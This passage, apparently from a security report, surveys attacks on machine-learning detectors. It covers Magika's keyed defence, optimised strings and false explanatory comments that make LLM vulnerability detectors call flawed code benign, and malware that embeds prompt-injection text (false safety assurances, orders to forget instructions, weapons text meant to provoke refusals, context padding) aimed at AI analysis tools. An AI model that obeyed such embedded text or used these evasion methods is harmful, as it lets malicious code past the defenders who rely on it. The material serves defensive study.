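This is much better than the results of the other defences, but the comparison is not quite fair because the attacker had up to 4,096 substitutes in the test of hidden positions, eight times as many as in the test of the key. More substitutes might have raised the 20%, though they would probably help less against the key than against hidden positions. A substitute with roughly the right positions reads mostly the same bytes as the target, while one with a randomly chosen key receives very different data.

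One round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file. Nasr and colleagues write that a single round does not heavily affect the model, but they show the loss of accuracy only in a chart, without stating a figure. An exact figure would be useful because, at 100 billion files a week, even a loss of 0.1 percentage points would mean 100 million more errors a week.

The defence protects Gmail only as long as the key and the private model stay secret. It also does not stop attackers from testing files on Gmail. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that, for an attacker with a large enough budget, such testing can work better than transferring attacks from another model. Anyone can open two Gmail accounts and see which attachments arrive, although delivery alone does not reveal Magika's label. Google can watch for suspicious attempts and block the accounts, which it could not do when attackers tested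 files on their own copies of the model.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed attacks can get past a similar, earlier key-based defence for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues tested their own defence, and as with PAD-SMA, a later attack designed specifically for it might do better. They claim only that attackers gain no advantage from having the public version of Magika, not that the defence stops every transfer attack.

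### Whether to publish the model

Publishing Magika made the attack on Gmail easier because attackers could download the exact model Gmail used, calculate its gradients and test unlimited files without Google noticing. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but argue that open models also let security researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Fratantonio and colleagues had published Magika so that more people would use it and help improve it, and had invited others to look for files that fool it.

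The Gmail study is weak evidence for this argument because its researchers worked for Google and could have examined the model even if it had not been published. Seven of the ten had also co-written the original Magika paper, so they had some interest in defending the decision to publish. hack.lu's *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats with ftguess* (2025) is better evidence because it comes from outside Google. It announces a conference talk on real cases in which file-type tools misidentified malware, and lists Magika among the tools that specially made files can fool.

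Secrecy alone would not have made Gmail safe either. Jana and Shmatikov called secrecy "a weak defense" after finding dozens of flaws in commercial scanners without access to their source code. But they were writing about secret program logic, which outsiders can often work out by testing and which takes effort to replace once they have. The private model, like a key, is easier to replace. If it were exposed, Google would have to retrain it but not redesign it. Training the original Magika took about a week.

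Google can also keep its secret key on its own servers. Such a key would be much harder to protect in a product like Cylance's, which ran on customers' machines.

Nasr and colleagues settled on publishing one version of Magika and using another in Gmail. This meets the standard Hong and colleagues proposed, that a published model should not make the private one easier to attack. Outsiders can still study Magika's design, but they can no longer test the exact model that protects Gmail's users. The researchers published the code for their defence but offer the attack code only to universities that ask.

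The arrangement gives less protection to other users of Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and does not mention deliberate evasion. Organisations that route files with the published model are still vulnerable to an attacker with full knowledge of it. To get the same protection, they would have to choose their own key and train their own model, but Google has not released the training data. If they handle few enough files, they could instead send doubtful ones to several specialised scanners, as Koch and colleagues recommend for polyglots.

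## Language models that check code for vulnerabilities before it is merged

Before software teams merge a change into their shared code, automatic checks usually compile the program and run its tests. Some teams have added a language model that rejects code it classifies as vulnerable. A contributor who wants to get a flaw merged is trying to evade a detector, like someone who emails a malicious attachment, but has to submit source code that still compiles.

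Sun and colleagues studied such a check, with no human reviewer and a contributor whose code the model has already flagged.

Some contributors submit flawed code on purpose, as researchers at the University of Minnesota did in August 2020 when they sent patches to Linux developers under false identities. Machek (2021) quotes a timeline of the affair in *Re*, a message to the kernel's mailing list. None of the flawed code reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

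The xz Utils case was more serious. In March 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that two versions of this compression tool, which many Linux systems include, contained malicious code that could give outsiders access to a system (*Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*, 2024). TechTarget reports that a maintainer known as Jia Tan had added the code through legitimate-looking updates. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered it after noticing that logins used too much processor time, as he explains in a message quoted in Gaynor's *Re* (2024).

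Neither case involved evading a deep learning detector. The Linux patches went to human reviewers, and Jia Tan already had the authority to publish releases.

### Earlier attacks on small models

Researchers had evaded much smaller vulnerability detectors before anyone tried to evade large language models. In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) applied eight behaviour-preserving transformations, such as splitting a function in two, to 6,803 C programs. One detector missed 9.9% of the flaws in the original test programs, and 68.1% when the test also included the altered versions. Experts spent about 105 hours checking 200 programs by hand to make sure the flaws had survived.

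Li and colleagues applied every transformation to every program regardless of the detector's output, so their result is closer to Risse and Böhme's measurements of ordinary edits than to the results of a guided search. They also built a defence that trains two different classifiers on altered programs and adjusts the features until the classifiers' outputs are similar. This defence reduced the miss rate to 19.2%.

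In *EaTVul*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tailored their edits to the detector. They trained a substitute model on public code and used it to find words that made it more likely to classify code as "safe". ChatGPT then wrote snippets that contained these words but had no effect on the program, and a search procedure selected the most effective ones. Adding these snippets to vulnerable functions evaded detection more than 83% of the time, except with the smallest additions, and succeeded every time in most tests with larger ones. Skylight had evaded Cylance's antivirus in much the same way. However, Sun and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues did not check whether the altered code still compiled.

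### Five edits against six language models

Sun and colleagues collected 5,000 flawed C and C++ functions from three public datasets. They tested four models with published parameters, including CodeAstra, which its developer trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and two models available only as online services, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. Each model had to label a function vulnerable or benign.

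The attack used five kinds of edit:

- renaming a variable
- adding a comment
- defining a macro (a named abbreviation that the compiler expands) that the program never uses
- adding a block that the compiler skips
- adding a branch whose condition is never true

Each edit inserts a short string of characters, chosen to change the model's verdict. To find a string, Sun and colleagues took ten flawed functions and used a model's gradients to improve the string step by step. They were trying to maximise this quantity:

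```
average over the ten functions of
[ log P(model answers "benign") - log P(model answers "vulnerable") ]
```

They then used the finished string unchanged on all the other functions. In the transfer attacks, they optimised the strings on a separate model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and used them against all six targets. For three of the open models, they also optimised strings directly on the target.

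Their main measure is complete resistance. Let T be the set of flaws that a model catches in unaltered code, and let R₁ to R₅ be the flaws in T that it still catches after each of the five edits. Then:

```
complete resistance = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |T|
```

Subtracting complete resistance from 1 gives the deliberate error defined at the start, but only for flaws the model caught at first and an attacker limited to these five variants. The table also shows how many of 500 safe functions each model wrongly flagged before any attack.

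| Model | Clean recall | Safe functions flagged | Complete resistance, transfer attack | Complete resistance, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 5.00% | 0.12% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | Not reported | 12.28% | 9.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 0.62% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.00% | Not possible |
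| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 55.96% | Not possible |

CodeAstra caught 3,454 of the 5,000 flaws in unaltered code. When Sun and colleagues optimised the strings directly on CodeAstra, it caught only four of those flaws under all five edits. With transferred strings, it caught about 173.

But CodeAstra was a poor detector even before the attack. It flagged 70% of the safe functions and about the same share of the flawed ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart. StarCoder2-15B may have flagged nearly everything. A detector that flagged every function under all conditions would score 100% for resistance, so complete resistance does not reveal this problem.

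GPT-5-mini did much better than the others, with 56% complete resistance. To check whether the 14-billion-parameter model was too weak a substitute for it, Sun and colleagues optimised variable names on a 32-billion-parameter model instead, but this raised their success rate against GPT-5-mini only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They could not optimise anything on GPT-5-mini itself, so 56% probably overestimates its resistance to a well-equipped attacker. The model caught about 41% of all the flawed functions under every edit, but it also flagged 54% of the unaltered safe ones, so a team using it would have to deal with many false alarms.

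The unused macro changed 87% of StarCoder2-15B's correct verdicts, while four other transferred edits each changed at most 4%. No edit was as effective against GPT-5-mini, where the five succeeded between 11% and 28% of the time. If these successes had been independent, about 34% of the flaws would not have been hidden by any of the five edits. The measured share was 56%, so the edits often worked on the same functions, and a sixth similar edit might add little.

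The edits also never made a model flag a safe function that it had previously labelled benign. In Risse and Böhme's tests on CodeXGLUE, by contrast, ordinary edits mainly caused false alarms. One would expect this difference if the contributor chooses the edits to get a "benign" verdict.

Sun and colleagues compiled 1,434 of the altered functions to check that the edits were usable. All compiled after four of the edits, and 90.9% compiled after renaming. They counted the failures as unsuccessful attacks. They did not run the programs, but comments, unused macros and skipped code can't affect what a program does.

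### Random text and optimised text

Sun and colleagues also inserted random strings in the same places, which shows how much of the effect came from optimising the text. In comments, random text changed 13.2% of correct verdicts, while optimised text of the same length changed 91.5%. The second figure matches their result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the transfer attack. If it is the same result, the optimised text worked this well even though the attacker never used the target's own gradients.

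If each random comment had an independent 13.2% chance of success, a contributor would need about 17 tries to match the 91% chance of a single optimised comment. In practice the tries would not be independent, so 17 would probably not be enough. Submitting 17 nearly identical changes with nonsense comments would also attract attention.

The results for renaming are less clear-cut. Random names changed between 7% and 30% of correct verdicts, depending on the model. Optimised names from the transfer attack changed between 1% and 35%, and on two models they did worse than random names had on any model:

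| Model | Optimised names, transfer attack | Optimised names, direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.7% | 43.5% |
| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 85.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | Not possible |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | Not possible |

An attacker therefore needs information about the target as well as a good search method. Names optimised on a half-billion-parameter relative of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B changed only 7% of the larger model's verdicts, compared with 93% for names optimised on the larger model itself. Keeping a model's parameters private protects it against this edit, but much less against some of the others.

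Direct attacks were not always stronger. On Llama3.1-8B, comments from the transfer attack changed 64.5% of verdicts, while comments optimised on the model itself changed 42.0%, probably because the optimisation got stuck on a mediocre string. An attacker could try both and keep whichever worked, so even the direct results may understate the worst case.

The 7–30% for random names does not measure accidental variation either, because the random names were meaningless, unlike the names developers choose. But it suggests that a developer could lose a correct warning just by renaming a variable.

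Sun and colleagues also tested a much simpler attack that needed no optimisation. They added a code comment containing a "benign" verdict, written in the format the model used for its answers. This changed between 55% and 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. They did not count it when measuring complete resistance because they consider it a separate weakness, but a contributor trying to evade the check would have no reason to avoid it.

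### Three defences and what they left open

The simplest defence was to delete all comments and compiler directives before the model reads the code. This completely stopped three of the five edits (comments, unused macros and skipped blocks), but had no effect on renamed variables or branches that never run. On Llama3.1-8B, adding a branch that never runs was alone enough to change 87% of correct verdicts in the direct attack.

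Deleting comments and directives also changed verdicts on ordinary code. Llama3.1-8B caught 1,685 flaws after the deletion and 1,552 before it, so they had been influencing its answers even without an attacker. Comments appear in 57% of the functions and directives in 13%, so the defence alters a large share of the code that honest developers submit.

The second defence made five copies of each function, renamed up to two variables at random in each copy, and took a majority vote. It lowered the success rate of optimised names from 43.5% to 34.6% on Llama3.1-8B, but only from 85.4% to 82.7% on CodeAstra and from 16.3% to 14.6% on StarCoder2-15B.

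RS-Del, which also takes a vote over altered copies, gives a guarantee because it deletes nearly all of each copy, which usually removes the attacker's changes. Renaming two variables per copy rarely removes them. If a function has ten variables and the attacker has renamed one, each copy has an 80% chance of keeping the attacker's name, and there is a 94% chance that at least three of the five copies keep it. Renaming more variables would remove the attacker's name more often, but might also make the model less accurate.

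For the third defence, Sun and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B on examples of all five edits. They then optimised new strings against the retrained model, which is a fairer test than reusing the old strings. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that each edit changed.

| Edit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Skipped block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
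| Branch that never runs | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Renamed variable | 43.5% | 89.6% |

The training nearly stopped two of the attacks from working but made renaming twice as effective. The model may have learned to ignore text in comments and skipped blocks, and to rely more on the names in the remaining code. Complete resistance rose from 0.13% to 3.88%, while clean recall fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. The model went from catching two of the 5,000 flaws under all five edits to catching about 48.

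Combining the defences might help, because deleting comments and directives leaves fewer edits for the training to cover. Sun and colleagues recommend combinations but did not test one. They also note that their optimised strings often look strange, so a tool that enforces a project's naming rules might reject them before a model checks the code.

### Comments with false explanations

A plausible explanation is harder to notice than a strange string. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, July 2026) tested comments in ordinary English that gave false reasons why a flaw was harmless. The attacker controls a coding agent, a language model that writes and submits code. The agent writes a new, flawed function and adds one of these comments.

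Most of the tests used null-pointer flaws, in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty, which usually makes it crash. The attack works as follows:

1. The agent writes a flawed function that compiles and passes the project's tests.
2. It submits the function to the detector and reads the detector's explanation of the flaw.
3. It finds the assumption on which the explanation depends, and writes a comment that contradicts it. For example, the comment might claim that another part of the program guarantees that the address is never empty. The detector cannot check this from the code it has.
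4. If the detector still flags the function, the agent revises the comment in response to the new explanation, for up to five rounds.

At each stage the agent tries the false claim in ten styles, such as a short note, a step-by-step analysis or a made-up report from a testing tool. The attack counts as successful if any style produces a "benign" verdict.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran this attack on four detectors and compared it with a fixed comment stating that the address was safe. They also repeated the attack with defences in place. The percentages are shares of the flaws that each detector caught when no comment was added.

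| Detector | Language model | Fixed comment | Adaptive comments | Adaptive, detector told to distrust comments | Adaptive, code first analysed without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

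The fixed comment usually failed, and the detectors often responded that a comment proves nothing. Claims that answered a detector's own explanation were much more likely to succeed. The style of the comment mattered less. Step-by-step analyses succeeded most often, at 81%, but even short notes worked 69% of the time when the agent could tailor and revise them. Made-up test results succeeded least often, at 46%, partly because tests might not cover every case.

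VulTrial was especially easy to mislead because of its design. Several copies of a language model debate whether the code is flawed, and one copy is assigned to defend the code. The false comment gave that copy an argument, which the others often accepted.

The attack depends on reading the detector's explanations. A team could hide them from contributors, but honest developers need them to fix their mistakes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru assume that the attacker can obtain the detector, which would also let the attacker make every attempt in private. With the five most useful styles, the attack succeeded roughly 90% of the time or more against every detector within about 30 queries.

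Some of the test functions may have been safe, in which case a "benign" verdict on them was correct. Wu and Nita-Rotaru began with 184 programming tasks based on real, repaired flaws and ended up with 125 functions. They relied on GPT-5-mini to confirm that each function contained a null-pointer flaw. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, that model flagged more than half of the safe functions, although it was answering a broader question there. Mislabeled functions could not account for most of the effect, because the fixed comment changed so few verdicts on the same functions. The attack also worked on another kind of flaw, the use of memory that the program has already released, with success rates between 73% and 100%.

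Telling detectors to distrust comments substantially helped only Vul-RAG. The others often acknowledged the instruction and then repeated the comments' false claim as fact. A separate analysis of the code without comments protected VulnLLM-R completely, but VulTrial reopened the question in its debate and usually reached the wrong answer.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru got their best results by having another language model remove any comment it could not confirm from the visible code. Only 0.4% to 2.8% of the misleading comments got through this filter. But the agent had written these comments to mislead the detectors, and was not allowed to revise them to get past the filter. Earlier tests of PAD-SMA, the Android detector, overestimated its robustness because the attacks were poorly adapted to it, and this test could have overestimated the filter's robustness for the same reason.

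They decided against deleting all comments because earlier studies had found that comments help models detect flaws. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B caught more flaws without comments and directives, with only slightly more false alarms. Whether deletion is worthwhile probably depends on the model.

### Accuracy and newer models

A team that chooses a detector by its accuracy on unaltered code may not get a robust one. CodeAstra and GPT-5-mini had similar recall on unaltered code, at 69% and 74%, but their complete resistance in the transfer attack was 5% and 56%.

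*SoK*, the December 2025 study mentioned earlier, found little correlation between accuracy and robustness. It tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the only small model, UniXcoder. The attacks were fixed edits such as misleading names and fake safety checks. UniXcoder was the most accurate on unaltered code, with an F1 score of about 85, compared with 61 to 66 for the large models. GPT-4o was the most robust, with an average change in accuracy of 4.4% relative to its starting level, compared with 19.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

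Seven models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation. GPT-4o's result is also less impressive than it looks, because its accuracy on one of the sets of functions was low before the attack, leaving few correct verdicts for the attack to change.

All of these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Sun and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025, and the ALIBI detectors use even smaller models or GPT-4o. The agent that wrote the ALIBI comments used Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer than any of the models it attacked. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that newer models may resist these edits better, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Attackers can also use newer models to write more convincing comments.

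### What running the code would change

The detectors in these three studies only read code. An agent that can also run it may be able to find an input that makes the program crash. A crash is much stronger evidence than a detector's label, because comments and variable names have no effect on a running program. If an input caused one of the ALIBI functions to access the empty address, the program would normally crash regardless of the comment.

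But the agent has to find such an input first, and it decides where to look by reading the code. Suppose that a change affects 40 functions and the agent has time to test only the ten that seem most suspicious. If a misleading comment moves a function from tenth place to eleventh, the agent won't test it, even if the comment doesn't convince the agent that the function is safe.

The tests by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, suggest this is a real problem. Even an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than those above, found crashing inputs less often after ordinary edits. Edits chosen to mislead the agent might lower its success rate further.

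A failed search also doesn't prove that the code is safe. If a check rejects a change only when the agent has produced a crash, it will raise few false alarms, but a contributor can get vulnerable code past it whenever the agent runs out of time. If the check also rejects code that merely looks suspicious, the contributor has to evade both the agent's reading of the code and its attempts to crash it, but false alarms become more common.

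Some flaws never cause a crash. A program that does not check whether a user may open a file will run normally and show the file to anyone. Confirming such a flaw requires knowing who should have access, and a false comment could mislead the agent about that too. Other flaws appear only with particular hardware or settings that the test environment may lack.

Conventional static analysis tools, which follow fixed rules and ignore comments, can cover part of this gap. Wu and Nita-Rotaru note that such tools could still catch the null-pointer flaws in their functions. Sun and colleagues tested only checks that rely on a language model alone, so their figures do not apply to checks that also use these tools or run the code.

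## Malware that carries text addressed to AI analysis tools

Malware analysts also use language models to read code, and since early 2025 some malware authors have put text addressed to those models in their files. The text has no effect when the malware runs. The malware authors hope it will make a model give the wrong verdict or none at all. This is prompt injection, the same technique Sun and colleagues used when they wrote false verdicts into code comments. The people using it in malware include a Russia-aligned hacking group. Security companies have documented many attempts but found much less evidence that they succeed.

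### One stream for the question and the file

When an analyst asks a language model whether a script is malicious, the model receives the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the script as a single sequence of text. Software can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but the same network processes everything. ESET, a Slovak security company, writes that today's models process trusted instructions and untrusted content "without dependable boundaries between the two".

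A language model gets its task from the text it receives, so a malware author can try to change that task by adding text to the file. MalConv does not have this weakness because it can only score files, though added bytes can raise or lower the score.

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, contrasts text embedded in malware with packing and encryption, which obstruct tools that examine a program's binary code. The embedded text targets a later step, in which software extracts readable text from a file and passes it to a language model for a verdict or an explanation.

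Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints for attacks on real programs. Adding text meets two of them easily, because software can insert the text automatically and the program still works as before. It does badly on the other two, because a person who opens the file will probably notice the text, and a simple clean-up can often remove it before it reaches the model.

Some malware authors include text meant to make the model declare the file harmless, either by claiming that the code is safe or by ordering the model to say so. Others want the model to refuse to analyze the file. Developers train language models to turn down dangerous requests, so a model that finds one in a file may stop without giving a verdict.

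The third aim is to hide the malicious code in a large amount of other material. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a file is longer than that, software has to shorten it and may cut out the malicious part. Even when the whole file fits, the model may miss a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones.

### The cases from 2025 and 2026

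The earliest case that Fetterman describes is FRUITSHELL, a short Windows script that lets an attacker run commands on a victim's computer by connecting it to the attacker's own. Its author began it with a two-line comment addressed to AI tools, claiming that the script only did some harmless arithmetic and needed no analysis. The script contains no code for that arithmetic. Assured (2025) describes FRUITSHELL as publicly available, and Fetterman cites a report by Google's threat researchers that attackers were using it.

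In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found its comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, and some were much more advanced. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a red team instructor, someone who teaches security staff to simulate attacks. This is probably the same comment, in which case it spread from teaching material to real malware. Its spread does not show that it fooled any product, because a malware author can easily paste in a comment and rarely learns how a defender's model responded to it.

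Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described Skynet, a Windows program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded to VirusTotal early that month. Skynet's author used text inside the program to order any model reading the file to forget its instructions, take on an unrelated task and reply that it had found no malware. The author stored this text as data because compilers discard comments.

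Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their original task. The program looked like an unfinished experiment. For example, it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point didn't know why the author had included the text, but suggested practical interest, technical curiosity, a personal statement or perhaps all three. The failure of one clumsy text against two models is weak evidence about how better texts would do, and Check Point expected more sophisticated attempts to follow.

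By June 2026, malware authors were also trying to make models refuse to analyze their code. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware whose JavaScript file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The malicious code came after the comment. Putting the comment first suits an attack on tools that give a model the beginning of a file.

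ESET reports that the security company Socket found what appears to be the same thing in malicious packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. In the same campaign, another company, StepSecurity, found text instructing models to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Although a model that refuses won't report a package as clean, either result would help the attacker if a scanner lets through every package it has not flagged.

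ESET also describes a package on npm, the equivalent collection for JavaScript, whose main file repeated a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began, apparently to fill the model's context window. ESET does not name a scanner that failed in any of these cases.

The best-attributed case became public at the end of August 2026. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reported that ESET had found a script by UAC-0099 in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099 is a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy companies. It hands targets on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only UAC-0099 uses to deliver further malware.

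A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and thinks UAC-0099 wanted an AI scanner to refuse before it reached the malicious code. ESET infers that the group expected the target to use such a scanner. This is plausible because the group had recently used other malware that checked whether conventional analysis tools were running. But ESET doesn't name any product that GuardBreaker stopped, so the case is evidence that the technique was used in a real attack, but not that it worked.

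### Cloudflare's experiment

Customers of the internet company Cloudflare can run small programs called Workers on its network, and Cloudflare uses language models to help find abusive ones. In March 2026, while investigating a surge of scripts that route internet traffic through Cloudflare to disguise it, its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI in several languages.

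Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports two experiments on whether such notices work. In the first, which took 2,700 calls to language models, the researchers put a block of notices at the top of short pieces of code. For most of the cheaper models, many notices made detection more likely. The second experiment was larger and used much more of each script:

1. The researchers took 100 scripts that they had confirmed to be malicious or abusive.
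2. They inserted comments containing false assurances of safety at random places in each script. The number of comments ranged from one to more than 1,000, and the language also varied.
3. They asked seven models to classify the scripts with and without the comments. This took 18,400 calls, or about 26 for each pair of script and model.

Cloudflare does not name the models. It calls four "non-frontier", meaning fast and cheap, and three "frontier", meaning a company's most capable. One of the cheap models was the easiest to deceive, and its detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments or fewer. A drop that large across 100 scripts is unlikely to be due to chance.

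Cloudflare concludes that the effect depends on a model's tier, but the cheap models differed considerably. A second flagged 91% of scripts containing 1,000 comments because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. A third caught fewer scripts when they contained comments, but the number of comments made almost no difference.

Small numbers of comments had little effect on one of the frontier models, and 1,000 comments raised its detection rate from 67% to 76%. This model resisted deception better than the cheap model, but it was no better at catching malware, since its detection rate without deception was about the same as the 67% the cheap model fell to when deceived.

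Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of the file the comments took up and by the size of the file:

| Scripts | Share detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments, average of all models | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| File smaller than 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| File larger than 3 MB | 12–18% |

Cloudflare infers that misleading comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a file, but file size could explain much of this pattern. The same 20 comments might fill a quarter of a small script but a negligible part of a large one. Files in the under-1% group are therefore larger than average, and models miss malware in large files anyway.

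A simplified example shows that file size alone could produce both detection rates that Cloudflare measured. The example assumes that comments have no effect, and that models catch 95% of small files and 15% of large ones. If 35% of all files are large, models catch 67% overall. If 52% of the files in the under-1% group are large, models catch 53% of that group. Cloudflare's breakdown by size gives some support to this explanation, because 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 points in one size group.

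The effect of file size is much larger than any effect of the comments, and Cloudflare calls it the most significant finding. The large files were mostly ordinary software libraries with a little malicious code added. As in the attack on Cylance's antivirus, harmless material was enough, and the attacker did not need text addressed to a model.

But two different failures contribute to the 12–18%. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB of text, so Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts for at least some models, and no model could take a whole file larger than 3 MB. If the cut removed the malicious code, the model could not have found it. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code in the text they received, but the detection rates by file size do not separate the two failures.

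At 1,000 comments or more, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by the share of comments, so the 99% covers only the cases in which a model gave a usable verdict. If one answer in five had been malformed, for example, a system that blocks files only on a clear "malicious" verdict would have blocked about 79% of the malicious files.

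The language of the comments also affected detection, especially when there were many comments. Russian comments raised one cheap model's detection rate by 14 points, and two frontier models flagged scripts with Chinese or Arabic comments more often than scripts with English ones. Another cheap model flagged scripts with English comments most often. Estonian comments tended to lower detection. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment can't show whether these models would also flag harmless code by Russian or Chinese developers more often.

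### The samples that Talos collected

Cloudflare's researchers wrote and inserted the misleading comments themselves, and acknowledge real attackers may write subtler ones. Talos worked from real malware, and Fetterman's study covers 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, which he sorts into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman concludes that such text is easy to add but works inconsistently.

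This is roughly in line with Cloudflare's result for its most easily deceived model, which fell from 90% to 67% and so missed about a quarter of the scripts it had caught at first. The two figures measure different things, though, and both describe favourable cases for the attacker. The 35% is for the best techniques only, and most of Cloudflare's models were harder to deceive. The best result is still more relevant to a defender, because malware authors can copy whichever text works best, as several did with the FRUITSHELL comment.

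A language model can give different answers to the same question, so running it more than once may reduce the embedded text's 35% success rate. If each run had an independent 35% chance of missing the malware, a defender could run the model three times and flag the file if any run classified it as malicious. All three runs would miss it only about 4% of the time. Repeating the run would not help if the text fooled the model every time in 35% of the files and never in the rest.

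Neither study measured text that an attacker had tailored to a particular model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's comments misled vulnerability detectors far more often after an agent revised them in response to a detector's explanations. A malware author usually can't see the explanations from a defender's model, but could refine the text against a public model if the defender uses the same one.

### How common this malware is

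Eighty-four samples in 19 months is an average of between four and five a month. Talos could count only samples whose text its searches recognised, so the true number is higher, but nothing suggests that the technique is common.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers AI-related malware in general. Unit 42 collected 405 samples and searched for them in records from its customers' computers. It found only 12 (3%). Most of the others were demonstrations, samples that companies had uploaded to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached.

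This is evidence that a large number of samples in public collections does not mean a large number of attacks. It is little help in assessing text addressed to AI tools, because Unit 42 counted any malware with some connection to AI, including cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in their file names. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as containing text meant for an AI analyst. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program whose developers had probably used a language model to write part of the code.

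The records from customers' computers also cover only December 2024 to June 2025. They end before Cloudflare found the script and before the malicious packages and GuardBreaker appeared, so they can't show how often attackers used these techniques in 2026.

Unit 42 identified each sample by its hash, which changes completely if one byte of the file changes, so its count would leave out copies that an attacker had altered for each victim. The count also doesn't measure how many victims each sample reached. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, turned up in more than 50 organisations.

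### Treating the file as evidence

Fetterman mainly advises building analysis systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Developers can label the file's contents as untrusted and warn the model not to follow instructions in them. That may help, but it relies on the model the attacker is trying to mislead, and false comments still misled most of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors after such a warning.

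Limiting the effect of the model's answer is more dependable. ESET advises that no single language model should decide alone that code is safe, and that a refusal should lead to further checks. A system could, for instance, count a model's "malicious" verdict against a file but never let a "safe" verdict cancel another tool's warning. Embedded text could then hide only malware that the other tools had also missed.

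The harm that embedded text can do also depends on the model's access to other software. If the model can only return a label, the worst result is a wrong label. However, Check Point noted that some analysts' setups let a language model run commands on a computer. ESET warns that attackers might hijack a model's calls to tools such as unpackers and use them to run malware.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the model reads a script. This would have removed the text from FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker, but not from Skynet, whose author stored it as data. Deleting a program's stored text as well would often remove useful evidence, such as the addresses the program contacts.

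Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones and asking the model specific questions, such as whether a script is used for phishing, instead of whether it is abusive in general. For long scripts, it recommends cutting the standard libraries so that the model receives the working code. Defenders would first have to check that the libraries match the official versions, because attackers could hide malicious code in a modified copy.

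### Using the text as a warning sign

Honest developers have little reason to assure an AI scanner that their code is safe, so such text is suspicious. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents a free toolkit from Talos for finding malware. One of its 24 or so filters looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit examines information about files, such as text that other tools have extracted and records of sandbox runs, without downloading or running the files.

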